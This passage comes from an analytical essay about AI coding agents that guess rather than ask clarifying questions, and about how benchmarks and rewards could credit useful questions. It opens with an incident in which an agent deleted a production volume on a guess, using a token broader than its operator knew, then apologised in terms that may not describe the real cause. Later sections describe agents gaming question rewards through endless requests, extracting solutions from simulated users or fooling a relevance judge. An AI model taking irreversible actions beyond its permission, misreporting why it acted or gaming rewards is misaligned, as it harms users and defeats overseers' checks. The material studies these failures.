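Asking permission to delete the volume would have been less certain to work. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. If it had asked whether it could delete "the staging volume", Crane might have agreed, because the question would have contained the same mistake. The agent needed to find out what the volume held before asking, and could have looked into that without help. Asking to use the domain token for a deletion would have revealed more, because Crane did not know the token allowed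 deletions.

The agent also wrote that it "should have asked you first", but this is weak evidence of why it acted as it did. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* notes that such systems generate text from patterns and can be sycophantic, so an apology prompted by the user may not describe the real cause.

It is also unclear whether a person had the chance to stop the command, because neither Crane nor Abdelwahab says which Cursor setting PocketOS used. Cursor can ask before every command, run commands automatically in an isolated environment, or run everything without asking, according to a thread on its forum, *'Composer 2 Fast' prompting to approve most, if not all*. An approval prompt might not have helped much, because this command identified the volume by a string of letters and numbers, and the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands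 they saw.

Crane reports that the agent already had explicit safety rules, and he argues that such rules cannot be the only protection. He wants services to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, and suggests typing the volume's name or approving the deletion by text message or email. An agent could type the name itself, so only approval through a separate channel would meet his requirement.

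The two accounts differ on whether a narrower token could have prevented the deletion. Crane writes that Railway's tokens could not be restricted, while Abdelwahab writes that narrower ones existed but that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. Railway's website already allowed 48 hours to reverse a deletion, and Railway has since applied the same delay to requests from programs. A customer would now have time to notice and undo a similar mistake, whether or not the agent had asked.

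## What training on completion teaches, and what rewarding questions changes

Agents may guess so often instead of asking for help because their training rewards it. Scale Labs, which published HiL-Bench, argues that popular benchmarks "reward confident autonomy" and that current training methods do not penalise an agent for confidently solving the wrong problem.

### From benchmark scores to fewer questions

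The full argument has four steps:

1. AI companies try to raise their models' scores on well-known benchmarks.
2. They train the models on tasks in the same format, with nobody to answer questions.
3. The training rewards only the runs that pass the checker.
4. A run that stops to ask never passes, so the model learns not to ask.

Researchers call this kind of training reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a task many times, an automatic check scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour in the higher-scoring attempts more likely. One common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares several attempts at the same task. In simplified form, it credits each attempt with its reward minus the group's average.

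Suppose a model attempts the release-branch task eight times. It asks which branch the user means in two attempts and guesses in the other six, and two of the guesses are right. If nobody answers the questions, only the two right guesses earn a reward of 1, so the average reward is 2/8, or 0.25. Subtracting that average gives each right guess a credit of 0.75 and each wrong guess or question a credit of −0.25. The six guesses average about +0.08, so training makes guessing more likely and asking less likely.

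Now suppose someone answers the questions, and both attempts that asked one pass. The average reward rises to 0.5, each attempt that asked gets +0.5, and the guesses average about −0.17. Training now favours asking, although the checker and the reward haven't changed.

If all eight attempts fail, they all score the same as the average, and the model learns nothing about asking. Training therefore discourages questions through tasks that the model can sometimes pass without an answer. Most of these tasks may already include the information the model needs, so it is right not to ask. But it may carry that habit over to tasks where information is missing.

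The evidence for the four steps is uneven. On benchmarks as targets, Microsoft AI (2026) describes its development process, which includes a method for reinforcement learning, as a "hill-climbing machine" and reports that the first model from it, MAI-Thinking-1, scored 52.8% on SWE-Bench Pro. So at least one laboratory uses such a benchmark to present its progress. This does not show that the laboratory trained the model to raise that score, or that the training affected how often the model asks for help.

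Researchers train models on tasks in the format of benchmarks. *SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) lists SWE-bench among the environments suitable for reinforcement learning. The claim that AI companies' own training tasks also leave out the user is an inference. On whether training rewards only success, Scale Labs writes that current methods optimise for pass rates and human preferences, but it gives no evidence from a company's training runs. It also asserts that benchmarks discourage asking, but does not test this in an experiment.

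Models still ask questions, so the strongest form of the conclusion is wrong. GPT-5.2 asked in most runs on two of the LHAW benchmarks after a warning about missing information, and Claude Code asks more often on complex tasks than on simple ones. Qwen 3 Coder, which never asked when it had the choice in *Ambig-SWE*, fits the argument better, but its behaviour alone does not show that completion training was the cause. A weaker claim is plausible, that completion training makes models ask less than they otherwise would. This follows from how the method assigns credit, but it is still an inference about the models people use.

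### Other reasons an agent might not ask

Prompts and harnesses can suppress questions in a model that is able to ask them. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Codex asked far more often when given a blunt instruction to ask or fail. Training therefore had not removed its ability to ask, though it may have made Codex less likely to ask by default.

AI companies may also want fewer questions because their users do. Anthropic's users approved nearly all permission prompts, and the company later made auto mode the default on several plans. A company could train its model to interrupt less for this reason, so a low rate of asking might be a product decision rather than a side effect of benchmarks. The evidence for this is indirect, since it concerns permission prompts rather than clarifying questions.

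A third possibility is that human ratings teach models to avoid asking questions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators read a conversation and rank several possible next replies. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that annotators undervalue questions because they cannot see the better answers those questions would lead to. An annotator may therefore rank a complete answer that assumes one meaning of "football" above a question about which sport the user means.

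Zhang and colleagues propose judging a question by the reply it leads to. The annotator answers the question and reads the model's second reply before rating the exchange. If a question and a direct answer do equally well, the direct answer is preferred, which discourages needless questions.

They tested this on short factual questions with simulated annotators, using answers that real people had given to each question. Three small models first learned from examples of clarifying questions. Two groups were then trained further on preferences between questions. One group's preferences came from a reward model trained on ratings of single replies, and the other's came from the results of the second reply. The F1 scores below, in percent, measure how well the final answers match what different users expected.

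| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Examples and ratings of single replies | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Examples and results of the second reply | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Judging questions by their results gave scores 4.4 to 5.6 points higher than using ratings of single replies. But all these models asked a question every time, and the ratings only compared one question with another. The comparison therefore shows that ratings of single replies are a poor way to identify useful questions, but not that such ratings make a model ask less.

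A separate version could choose between asking and answering. Training Llama 2 on the results of the second reply raised how often it asked from 12% to 56% of cases, so preferences can evidently change the rate of asking a great deal. Ratings that undervalue questions would plausibly lower that rate, but the experiment did not test this.

### One model trained twice

To separate these explanations, researchers could train two copies of one model on the same mix of complete and incomplete tasks, with the same prompt, harness, question tool, checker and number of attempts. Both copies would receive a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. A simulated user would answer one copy's questions with the missing information, while the other copy would get no answers.

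The researchers would then give the original model and both trained copies new tasks with a user who answers questions. If completion training without a user discourages questions, the copy that never got answers should ask about fewer gaps than the original model and the other copy do. If both copies changed by the same amount, the lack of answers would not be the cause. The final test must also include tasks with no missing information, because the copy that got answers might have learned to ask about everything.

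This experiment would not show how much human ratings contribute. To find that out, researchers could measure how often a model asks for help before and after each stage of its training. A company could do this with versions of the model it already has.

### Rewarding only the result, with someone to answer

*SWEET-RL* comes close to one half of that experiment. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues built ColBench, a set of tasks where an agent works with a simulated person to write a Python function or design a web page. In the Python tasks, the agent gets a general description of a function of up to 50 lines that omits details such as how to handle unusual input. The simulated person can see the reference code and explains the details when the agent asks, for up to ten rounds. Ten hidden tests then determine whether the agent gets a reward of 1 or 0, and asking a question earns nothing by itself.

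A single reward at the end makes it hard for the agent to learn which of its messages helped. If it asks an excellent question in the second round and makes a coding mistake in the tenth, the whole run fails, and the training may discourage the question along with the mistake. SWEET-RL deals with this by training a second model, called a critic, to score each turn:

1. The critic compares conversations that had better and worse final results.
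2. It sees the reference solution, which the agent cannot see, so it can learn which questions concerned something important.
3. The agent then trains on the critic's scores for its individual messages.

This raised the success rate by six percentage points over other training methods for multi-turn conversations and brought Llama 3.1 8B up to the level of GPT-4o on these tasks.

Every method in the comparison had a simulated person to answer questions, so the comparison cannot show what training without one would have done. It does show that an agent can learn from a completion reward on tasks where it has to ask questions. Rewarding only success may therefore be less of a problem than having no one who can answer.

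The reward does not penalize questions, however, so a run that succeeds after nine questions gets the same reward as one that succeeds after two. A real user would clearly prefer the second, because it takes less of their time.

### Rewarding relevant questions

In HiL-Bench, Trinh and colleagues describe agents' reluctance to ask for help as a training problem rather than a lack of capability. To test this, they trained the open model Qwen3 32B by rewarding the questions it asked. They did this separately for database and software tasks, each time training the model on 120 tasks and testing it on 30 others.

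Ask-F1, the benchmark's combined measure of relevance and coverage, gives a single score at the end of a run. The researchers replaced it with rewards that the agent could learn from more easily:

- A question about an unresolved blocker earns 0.3.
- An irrelevant question, or a repeated one about a resolved blocker, loses 0.1.
- At the end, the agent earns the share of the task's blockers that it asked about.

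If a task has five blockers and the agent asks one good question about each, it earns 5 × 0.3 + 1, or 2.5. If it resolves four blockers with ten questions, it earns 4 × 0.3 − 6 × 0.1 + 0.8, or 1.4. An agent that never asks earns 0. The table shows Scale Labs' results, in percent, on the 30 test tasks in each domain.

| Measure | Before training | After training in the same domain |
|---|---|---|
| Ask-F1, database tasks | 18 | 46 |
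| Pass@3, database tasks | 11 | 24 |
| Ask-F1, software tasks | 4 | 21 |
| Pass@3, software tasks | 1 | 7 |

Pass rates rose even though the reward did not include passing. Agents can seldom pass these tasks without answers to their questions, so most of the new passes probably came from better questions. But with 30 test tasks, the 13-point gain on database tasks is about four tasks and the 6-point gain on software tasks is about two, so the evidence for higher pass rates is much weaker than the evidence for better questions.

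Training in one domain also helped in the other. Ask-F1 rose from 18% to about 30% on database tasks after training on software tasks, and from 4% to about 12% on software tasks after training on database tasks. Scale Labs concludes that the model learned to detect uncertainty it could not resolve, rather than learning rules specific to one kind of work.

A simpler explanation for at least part of the transfer is that the model learned to use the question tool more often. Every task in both domains has three to five blockers, and the agent uses the same harness and question tool throughout, so asking more often would resolve more blockers in both. The gains in precision after training in the same domain suggest that the model learned more than this, but measuring how much more would require tasks without blockers.

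*Asking What Matters* (2026) uses a more selective reward for software tasks. The researchers first used 700 incomplete tasks to estimate how much each kind of missing information affects an agent's results. They then trained a model, CLARITI, to prefer questions that are relevant to the task and that the user can answer.

CLARITI asks all its questions before another agent starts work, so it does not face the gaps that appear halfway through a HiL-Bench task. It scored 36.8%, about the same as GPT-5, but asked an average of 3.0 questions, compared with 5.1 for GPT-5. In the same study, results often stopped improving, or got worse, as the number of questions grew. Extra questions can bring in irrelevant information and take up the user's time.

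### How much a request should earn

In *ProactiveBench*, De Min, Roy and colleagues (2026) varied the reward for asking. Their benchmark gives models an image that does not show enough to answer a question, and the models can ask for a better one. If blocks hide an object, for example, a model can ask the user to move them. The 22 models tested were correct in 79.8% of cases when they saw a clear image from the start, but their accuracy was more than 60 percentage points lower when they had to ask for one.

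The researchers trained two of the weaker models, LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-3B, on both clear and unclear images. They used roughly 27,000 training examples, according to The Decoder's *AI models would rather guess than ask for help, researchers find*. A correct answer earned 1, a wrong answer or "I don't know" earned 0, and a suitable request earned a fixed reward, r, set at 0.5, 0.75 or 1.

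A model that has a probability p of answering correctly has an expected reward of p if it answers and r if it asks, so it should ask when p is below r. Raising r from 0.5 to 0.75 raises the confidence the model needs before answering from 50% to 75%. With r = 1, answering never has a higher expected reward than asking, so the model has no incentive to answer.

| Model | Reward for a request | Correct answers (%) | Requests per task |
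|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | Before training | 11.0 | 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.5 | 37.4 | 0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.75 | 38.6 | 1.2 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | Before training | 4.5 | 0.3 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 1 | 40.7 | 3.7 |

With r = 1, Qwen behaved much as the calculation predicts. It averaged 15.1 requests per task and rarely answered correctly. On one of the seven task types, which uses video frames, its accuracy fell to 5.4%, compared with 55.6% for r = 0.75. LLaVA-NeXT did not collapse under the same reward, and its 40.7% was higher than either of the Qwen results in the table. An equal reward therefore creates a risk of endless requests, but the number of requests also depends on the model and its training.

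The training covered only sketches and cropped photographs. On the five other types of task, Qwen's average accuracy rose from 12.5% to 35.0% with r = 0.75, so the habit of asking carried over to new tasks. It carried over less well when blocks hid the object. Qwen found the object in only 13.6% of those cases, although it recognised the same objects every time in clear images.

### Earning the reward without helping

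Qwen's endless requests show how a reward for questions can fail. In training, each example ended after one reply, so a request earned its reward immediately and the model never had to use the better image. In the test, each task limited the number of requests, and a model that used them all without answering failed.

The HiL-Bench reward has a similar weakness. An agent that asks five good questions and then submits no work gets the full reward of 2.5. The trained model's pass rate rose, so it did not do this, but longer training could make the agent better at asking while its work stays the same or gets worse. Adding a reward for passing would reduce this risk.

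The penalty for irrelevant questions is also small. In a task with four blockers, a question that finds a new blocker earns 0.55 (0.3 plus a quarter of the final reward), and an irrelevant one loses 0.1. Asking therefore raises the expected reward if the question has more than about a 15% chance of being relevant. Scale Labs chose the unequal amounts to encourage exploration, which makes sense early in training, but a user might be less happy with an agent that asks six questions to find one that matters.

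An agent could also learn to exploit the model that decides whether a question is relevant. That model is Llama 3.3 70B, and its judgments agreed well with people's on the questions that ordinary agents ask. But an agent trained against it for long enough might find wordings that it accepts but a person would consider vague.

*Clarify or Answer* (2026), another study of questions about images, bases part of its reward on form alone. The model earns 0.5 if its output ends with a question mark and has fewer than 50 words, and loses 0.5 otherwise. "Is that right?" would earn this 0.5 but should not earn the full reward, because other parts favour questions that target the missing context and penalise those that merely rephrase the user's question.

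In the same study, one component learns from labelled examples whether to ask or answer, and another writes the questions. Only the second trains on these rewards for well-formed questions, so the model cannot earn more reward by asking more often. However, this method requires labels for when a question is necessary, which De Min and colleagues point out are rarely available.

Rewarding only the final result avoids rewarding useless questions, but the agent may learn to extract the solution from the simulated user. In ColBench, the simulated user can see the reference code. It is not allowed to write code for the agent, but an agent with ten rounds could ask it to explain the reference code piece by piece. A real user who knows only roughly what they want could not answer such questions.

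Something similar may have happened in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues. Their simulated users knew the expected answer, and asking raised the models' scores even on questions with only one meaning. Llama 2 scored 25.4% on these questions when it answered directly and 38.3% when it always asked first. The researchers removed replies that contained the answer, but a reply can narrow the possibilities without containing it. A model trained this way has a reason to ask for hints even when the user's request is already clear.

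### Tests in which nothing is missing

A model trained to ask questions should also be tested on complete tasks, where every question is unnecessary. Scale Labs reports no such test for its trained Qwen model. All the HiL-Bench tasks contain blockers, so neither the training nor the test could show whether the model had learned not to ask when it had all the information it needed. The researchers had versions of the tasks with all the answers included, and could have counted the model's questions on those.

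ColBench has the same limitation, because all its tasks start with details missing. ProactiveBench does better in training, where the model learns from clear images that it can sometimes answer at once. But its main test leaves out images that models often recognise at first sight. The test can therefore detect a model that keeps asking after the picture has become clear, but not one that makes a single needless request about an image it could already read.

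Zhang and colleagues' 1,960 test questions included 788 with only one meaning. The version of Llama 2 that could decide whether to ask matched the human labels for ambiguity 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for a system that asked equally often but at random. A separate model trained only to make this decision reached 59.0%.

The researchers offer a reasonable defence of the lower figure. Their model learned to ask when a question would improve its answer, which can differ from when people consider the request ambiguous. Asking is pointless if the model cannot use the reply. Their defence is supported by another measure, which counts a direct answer as the right decision only if the question was clear and the model's answer was correct. On this measure, the model scored 61.9%, compared with 57.7% for the separate model and 55.4% for random choice. These scores do not show how often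 the model asked about clear questions that it could have answered without help.

*CLEAT* (2026) reports stronger results for an agent trained to weigh the value of asking a question. On a test set with both vague and complete instructions, the agent asked questions in response to 85.6% of the vague ones and chose correctly between asking and answering in 83.95% of all cases. Other methods asked questions for a similar share of the vague instructions but had much lower overall accuracy, which means they asked more often when nothing was missing.

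Calculating the rate of needless questions from the overall figure requires knowing how many of the instructions were complete. If half were, the agent would have asked needless questions about roughly 18% of the complete ones. Given 100 tasks, 10 of them incomplete, the same agent would ask about roughly 9 of the incomplete tasks and 16 of the complete ones.

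## How a benchmark could give credit for appropriate help requests

A benchmark can weigh the value of a question against its burden when it scores a finished run, much as *CLEAT* does in training. The table compares seven scoring rules, most of which appear in some form in the benchmarks and training methods above. For each rule, the last column gives an easy way for an agent to gain points without being more useful.

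| Scoring rule | What it rewards | How an agent could exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Answer questions and score only the outcome | Getting the missing information and using it | Ask about everything |
| Charge for each question | Asking only when the answer is worth the price | Pack many questions into one message |
| Subtract points for wrong results | Holding back when a guess would probably fail | Decline every hard task |
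| Score questions by precision and recall | Relevant questions that cover the gaps | Ask good questions and then do poor work |
| Pair complete and incomplete versions of each task | Asking only when something is missing | React to short text or to traces of a deletion |
| Credit a run that asks with its full-information result | Recognising that help is needed, with no simulated user | Ask anything at all on every task |
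| Give partial credit for a safe stop | Leaving things alone when nobody can answer | Stop whenever a task looks difficult |

τ-bench, LHAW and Dialogue-SWEBench answer the agent's questions and score only the outcome, which requires the smallest change to an existing checker. It takes even less work to give a run that asks for help the score the agent gets with complete instructions. Huang and colleagues used this method on AM-Bench only to estimate how much answers would have helped, so the agents had no reason to exploit it. As an official score it would be easy to exploit, because an agent could open every task with "Can you tell me more?" and receive the full-instruction score.

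Rewarding questions for their own sake is risky because asking more does not always help. *PersonaCUABench* required GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one clarifying question on every task, up from 38% of tasks without the requirement. The average completion score went from 0.434 to 0.421, a change too small to distinguish from chance, and the agent took about 38 steps per task instead of 28.

### An invented example with 100 tasks

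The following example is invented to show how the rules rank different agents. A benchmark has 100 tasks, and 40 of them lack information that only the user has. Three agents are equally capable. Each solves 80% of tasks when it has all the information and 20% when it has to guess. They differ only in when they ask:

- The guesser never asks.
- The constant asker asks one question on every task.
- The selective asker asks one question on 30 of the 40 incomplete tasks and on 3 of the 60 complete ones.

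A reply supplies everything that is missing. If nobody replies, the question ends the run with a score of zero.

| Scoring | Guesser | Constant asker | Selective asker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody answers | 56 | 0 | 47.6 |
| Someone answers | 56 | 80 | 74 |
| Someone answers, 0.1 off per question | 56 | 70 | 70.7 |
| The same, and 0.5 off per wrong guess on an incomplete task | 40 | 70 | 66.7 |

The guesser solves 48 of the 60 complete tasks and 8 of the 40 incomplete ones, for a total of 56. When nobody answers, the selective asker fails the 33 runs in which it asks. It solves 80% of the 57 complete tasks on which it doesn't ask and 20% of the 10 incomplete tasks on which it guesses, for a total of 47.6. With answers, it solves 48 complete tasks, 24 of the incomplete tasks it asks about and 2 of the other incomplete tasks, for a total of 74.

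Each agent comes first under at least one rule, but the guesser does so only when nobody answers. When someone does answer, which of the other two leads depends on c, the number of points deducted per question. The constant asker scores 80 − 100c and the selective asker 74 − 33c, so the selective asker leads once c is above 6/67, or about 0.09. At c = 0.1, the constant asker regains the lead if each wrong guess also loses more than about 0.09 points.

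This reversal is reasonable, because a user is better off with the agent that asks too much if wrong guesses are harmful enough. The selective asker avoids 57 needless questions, worth 5.7 points, but fails to ask on 10 tasks where it needed to. An agent that asked on exactly the 40 incomplete tasks would beat both, with 76 points in each of the last two rows. Without a penalty for questions, it would tie with the constant asker at 80.

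Scoring the questions themselves ranks the agents differently. With one possible question per incomplete task, the constant asker has 40% precision and 100% recall, for an F1 score of 57%. The selective asker has 91% precision and 75% recall, for an F1 of 82%. If the benchmark dropped the 60 complete tasks, the constant asker's F1 would rise to 100% and the selective asker's to only 86%. Ask-F1 has this weakness on HiL-Bench, which has no complete tasks.

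A stricter scoring method would pair a complete and an incomplete version of every task. An agent would pass a pair only by asking about the incomplete version and not about the complete one. The guesser and the constant asker would pass no pairs. The selective asker would pass about 71% (0.75 × 0.95) if its decisions on the two versions were independent. This score doesn't measure whether the agent finishes the work, so it can only supplement a completion score.

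### Changing the score when nobody can answer

A benchmark with no simulated user could still stop favouring guesses by penalising wrong ones. If it subtracts 0.5 points for each wrong guess on an incomplete task, the guesser's score falls to 40 and the selective asker's to 43.6. The selective asker scores higher than the guesser whenever the penalty is above 0.35. If the designers don't know which tasks are incomplete, they could subtract 0.5 points for every wrong result on any task, which would give the guesser 34 and the selective asker 37.9.

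Partial credit for stopping can have the same effect if the amount is right. A guess on an incomplete task earns 0.2 points on average, so guessing would still score better if stopping earned less than that. With 0.3 points for each stop on an incomplete task, the selective asker scores 56.6, the guesser 56, and the constant asker 12. If the benchmark gave 0.8 points for a stop on any task, the constant asker would lead with 80 points despite finishing no tasks.

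An agent that stops to ask for help should also earn credit only if it has left its environment unchanged, because asking a question at the end of a run does not undo an earlier deletion. A benchmark could test for this with the check that Ji and colleagues use for side effects.

### How much should a question cost?

Ta, Nguyen and their co-workers built a benchmark with explicit prices. Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *One More Turn, Less Regret*, gave models ambiguous factual questions and let them question a simulated user for up to five turns. The user has one of several possible meanings in mind. The reward for a conversation is

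R = U − C − P.

U is 1 if the model settles on the right meaning and 0 otherwise. C is a deduction for the tokens the model writes. P is the sum of penalties for events such as asking an irrelevant question or asking a question after the meaning is already clear.

| Model | Right meaning (%) | Questioning turns | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 4.1 | 79.3 | 1.2 | 0.66 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.5 | 2.1 | 0.44 |
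| DeepSeek V4 Flash, with reasoning | 73.2 | 1.1 | 0.61 |
| K2-Think V2 | 74.5 | 4.1 | −4.24 |

Models with nearly the same success rate got very different rewards. Penalizing tokens rather than turns can make a large difference. K2-Think V2 took about twice as many turns as Llama 4 Scout, but its token penalty was 21 times as high. At 4.58, that penalty was more than four times the reward for a right answer. The likely reason is a long chain of reasoning, which takes computing time but may never be read by the user. A token penalty therefore measures something different from a penalty for using the user's attention.

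Ta and colleagues also compare each model with a reference strategy that faces the same penalties for asking and the same possible meanings of the request. They call the shortfall regret and rescale it so that 0 matches the reference strategy and 1 matches the best immediate answer. The rescaling adjusts for asking being much more useful on some tasks than on others. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 0.56, so its questions captured less than half of the available gain. On product searches, the best of three models scored 0.99, hardly better than making the best immediate recommendation.

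Training rewards differ widely in how much they penalize asking for help. *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) measures the user's effort in turns and tokens on a scale from 0 to 1 and weights it at 0.01, against a task score of up to 1. In the invented example, the constant asker would lose at most one of its 80 points and stay well ahead of the selective asker. *When and What to Ask* (2026) deducts 0.8 for a question that misses every listed gap and 2.0 for answering before the last turn. The penalty for a useless question is therefore always smaller than the penalty for an early answer. This makes sense if every training request has a gap, but otherwise it would encourage needless questions.

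*PACT* (2026), a study of robots that assist people, uses a "Clarification Utility" instead of a separate penalty for questions. When the robot asks nothing, this score equals the average quality of its assistance. Each question lowers the score unless the assistance improves enough to make up for it. This trade-off is built into the formula, so a reader cannot easily change it to suit another user.

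Since the order depends on the penalties, a benchmark should publish them and tell them to the agent. An agent that doesn't know the penalties can lose points for a sensible guess about how much the user minds being interrupted. Kalai and colleagues likewise argue that instructions should state the penalty for wrong answers. But an agent that is told the penalties no longer has to judge for itself how much a question burdens the user. Testers could partly address this by varying the penalty for asking and checking that the agent asks less as it rises.

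*IDRBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that write research reports, gives separate figures for how well the finished report matches the task and how many turns and tokens the interaction took, and leaves readers to weigh them. In the invented example, the results would be listed as 80 tasks solved with 100 questions and 74 solved with 33. Readers could then decide for themselves how much each question should count, but they would have no single ranking. Publishing both the separate figures and a combined score seems best, because many readers will only look at the ranking.

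### Errors by the judge

Any rule that scores questions relies on a judge, usually a language model, to decide which ones are relevant. The judge in HiL-Bench rejects 9% of relevant questions. In the invented example, if the agent guesses after each such rejection, the constant asker loses about 2.2 points and the selective asker about 1.6. Both losses exceed the 0.7-point gap between the two askers when the question penalty is 0.1. Ta and colleagues also accept that their software may mark a useful question as irrelevant.

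Benchmark makers can limit the damage from wrong decisions by having people check a sample, publishing the error rate and treating small differences in score as ties. They could also judge questions by their effect on the result. In training, *CLEAT* compares two continuations from the same point in a run, one in which the agent gets the answer to a chosen question and one in which it continues without being given that answer. The question's value is the difference between the final results, after deducting any penalty for interaction. The agent may still ask its own questions in the second continuation, so the method measures only what the chosen question adds.

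A benchmark that did this would not need a judge of relevance, and it would give no credit when the agent received a relevant answer and ignored it. But it would have to repeat both continuations several times to average out chance, which would take a lot of computing time for tasks that last hours. Tao and colleagues use a check on DiscoBench that takes less computing time. One of the scores counts a question only if it was the right one and the agent then got past the step it concerned.

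### Many questions in one message

If a benchmark penalizes each message, an agent can lose fewer points by sending one long list of questions. HiL-Bench prevents this by answering only one question per message. *iPrefBench* (2026) tests agents that operate a phone, and its judge splits each message into separate requests and counts them all. Repeated requests count again, but the score credits each piece of missing information only once. This also prevents an agent from raising its precision by repeating a good question, which Ask-F1 allows.

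*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* instead penalizes length. In its main tests, the penalty applies to words beyond the first 100 in an agent's message and beyond the first 50 in a user's reply. *When and What to Ask*, by contrast, gives its highest reward, 1.0, to a message that covers every missing point, and 0.8 to one that covers only some.

These rules conflict because their designers made different assumptions about what bothers users. Three short questions in one message may be easier to deal with than three interruptions an hour apart, but a list of 20 questions is not. A benchmark could deduct points for each interruption and a smaller number for each request within it. The quality of the message matters too. On *iPrefBench*, agents sometimes asked which colour or seating section the user wanted without listing the options shown on the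 screen, so the user had to go and look.

### Getting the solution out of the simulated user

An agent might use its questions to extract the solution instead of the missing facts. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask When It Pays*, address this for simulated robots that must find one particular object, such as a certain laptop, in a building with several. In earlier tests, a robot could raise its success rate by asking for directions again and again. Their benchmark sets a different price for each kind of question:

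- 0.103 to confirm that an object in view is the right one
- 0.162 to ask which room or area it is in
- 0.182 to ask what it looks like
- 0.240 to ask which way to go

A successful run scores e^(−w), where w is the sum of the penalties for all its questions. A run that asks for confirmation once earns 90% of the point, one that asks for directions once earns 79%, and one that asks for directions five times earns 30%. The simulated user never gives coordinates or exact commands. Before each decision, Zhao and colleagues show the agent the relative penalties and how many questions it has left.

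The penalty for each kind of clue is based on how useful that clue appears to be in navigation instructions written by people. This suits a test of how well a robot finds its own way, but not a test of how well it serves its user. Someone who knows the building may find it easier to say "turn left" than to describe the laptop, and would be glad that the easier answer also helps the robot more. Every failed run also scores zero, so extra questions don't lower the score of a run that would fail anyway.

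The simplest way to keep a coding agent from extracting the solution through questions is to limit what the simulated user knows. HiL-Bench returns only a stored answer for each piece of missing information, while the simulated user in ColBench can see the finished code. Stored answers are less natural, but an agent cannot use them to get the rest of the solution.

### Users who differ

No single penalty for asking for help suits every user. A beginner may want to discuss every choice, while an engineer running ten agents may want each one to ask only in an emergency. Ta and colleagues similarly note that extra confirmation may be preferable in high-stakes applications.

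Users also differ in how well they answer, and a test with only cooperative users can hide differences between models. With a cooperative simulated user, Qwen 3.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick scored almost the same reward, 0.566 and 0.565. With a vague user, Qwen scored 0.433 and Llama 0.529. With a user who contradicted themselves, Qwen scored 0.400 and Llama 0.490.

A benchmark can publish results for a few types of user, each with stated scoring penalties. Two or three types would be enough to show whether the ranking is stable. If one agent leads under all of them, the choice of penalties hardly matters. If the order changes, a company can use the results for the type closest to its own staff or customers.

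### Keeping older scores comparable

If an established benchmark added a user and new penalties, its results could no longer be compared with earlier ones. Designers can avoid this by keeping the original tasks and score, without a user, to measure how well an agent works by itself, and scoring the incomplete versions of the tasks as a separate test. HiL-Bench already reports results with all the answers supplied, which helps distinguish agents that lack the skill to do a task from those that fail to ask for what they need.

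Some of the older scores are also becoming less informative. In October 2026, Scale Labs listed three agents scoring above 99% on SWE-Bench Pro V2, a newer version of its coding benchmark. The best score on HiL-Bench was just under 80%, which leaves more room to tell good agents apart. The gap does not measure the effect of having to ask, because the tasks differ in other ways too.

### When the user doesn't know either

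All these rules assume that a good question gets a useful answer. In *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) study tasks where the information the agent needs is in the project but the user doesn't have it. In their main example, an online checkout keeps timing out, and the owner asks the agent to add a module that retries the payment. The payment records show that most of the timed-out payments went through, so a simple retry would charge those customers twice. The owner hasn't noticed this, so the agent would learn nothing by asking about it.

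Liu and colleagues propose that an agent should treat an instruction as evidence of what the user needs, and work out the rest from the project. They call this ability outcome alignment. Their benchmark, TiGanEval, has 40 software tasks and 24 research tasks, each with five requirements that a program can check. The owner's first message covers none of the five in 39% of tasks, one in 50% and two in 11%. The agent can find the others in the code, in the records or by running experiments.

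1. The agent receives the owner's message, explores the project and submits its work.
2. If the work fails a requirement, the simulated owner describes a visible consequence, such as a customer who was charged twice, without stating the rule behind it.
3. The agent revises the work, with up to four submissions in all.

The agent may ask the owner questions during the run. The owner answers from what they know, and otherwise replies "I do not know" and tells the agent to find out from the project. If the agent asks a fourth question in a row, the run ends and the harness submits the work as it stands.

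For comparison, the agents also did the tasks with complete instructions, and with the owner's message plus a prompt to carry it out literally. The table gives the percentage of tasks on which each of five models, out of the twelve tested, met all the requirements.

| Model | Complete instructions | Literal, first submission | Own judgement, first submission | Own judgement, after four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
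| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 81.3 | 10.9 | 28.1 | 62.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 81.3 | 18.8 | 25.0 | 60.9 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 78.1 | 9.4 | 10.9 | 31.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 75.0 | 3.1 | 21.9 | 59.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.1 | 3.1 | 10.9 | 29.7 |

The eight strongest models scored 53 to 67 points lower on their first submission than with complete instructions. They did better when they used their own judgement than when they followed the message literally, but most of the later improvement came from the owner's complaints. After the first submission, they fixed 37% to 59% of newly reported problems by the next submission, but met at most 18% of the remaining requirements before the owner had noticed anything wrong. Having models write a plan first did not raise the success rate of any of the three tested that way.

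Liu and colleagues then examined 100 failed runs and found that the agent had mishandled the evidence in 72. In 25 of those, the agent followed a rule it had made up, although the project documented a different one. In 21, the agent's own test run printed the violation, but the agent never fixed it. Asking the owner more questions would not have helped in either case.

In TiGanEval the project always contains the answer, while in HiL-Bench it never does. An agent trained to ask whenever something is missing would therefore do badly on TiGanEval, and one trained to keep searching would do badly on HiL-Bench. Real work includes both situations. Liu and colleagues had people examine 100 real coding sessions and found that 56% of the first instructions were incomplete. Of the useful requirements that users added later, 52% could have been inferred from what the agent had seen by then. That evidence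 included errors from the agent's own work, so the share it could have inferred at the start is probably lower.

A benchmark that gives credit for questions should include tasks where the agent can find the missing information itself, and give no credit for asking for it. *iPrefBench*, for example, gives no credit for a request when the agent can infer the answer from the user's history.

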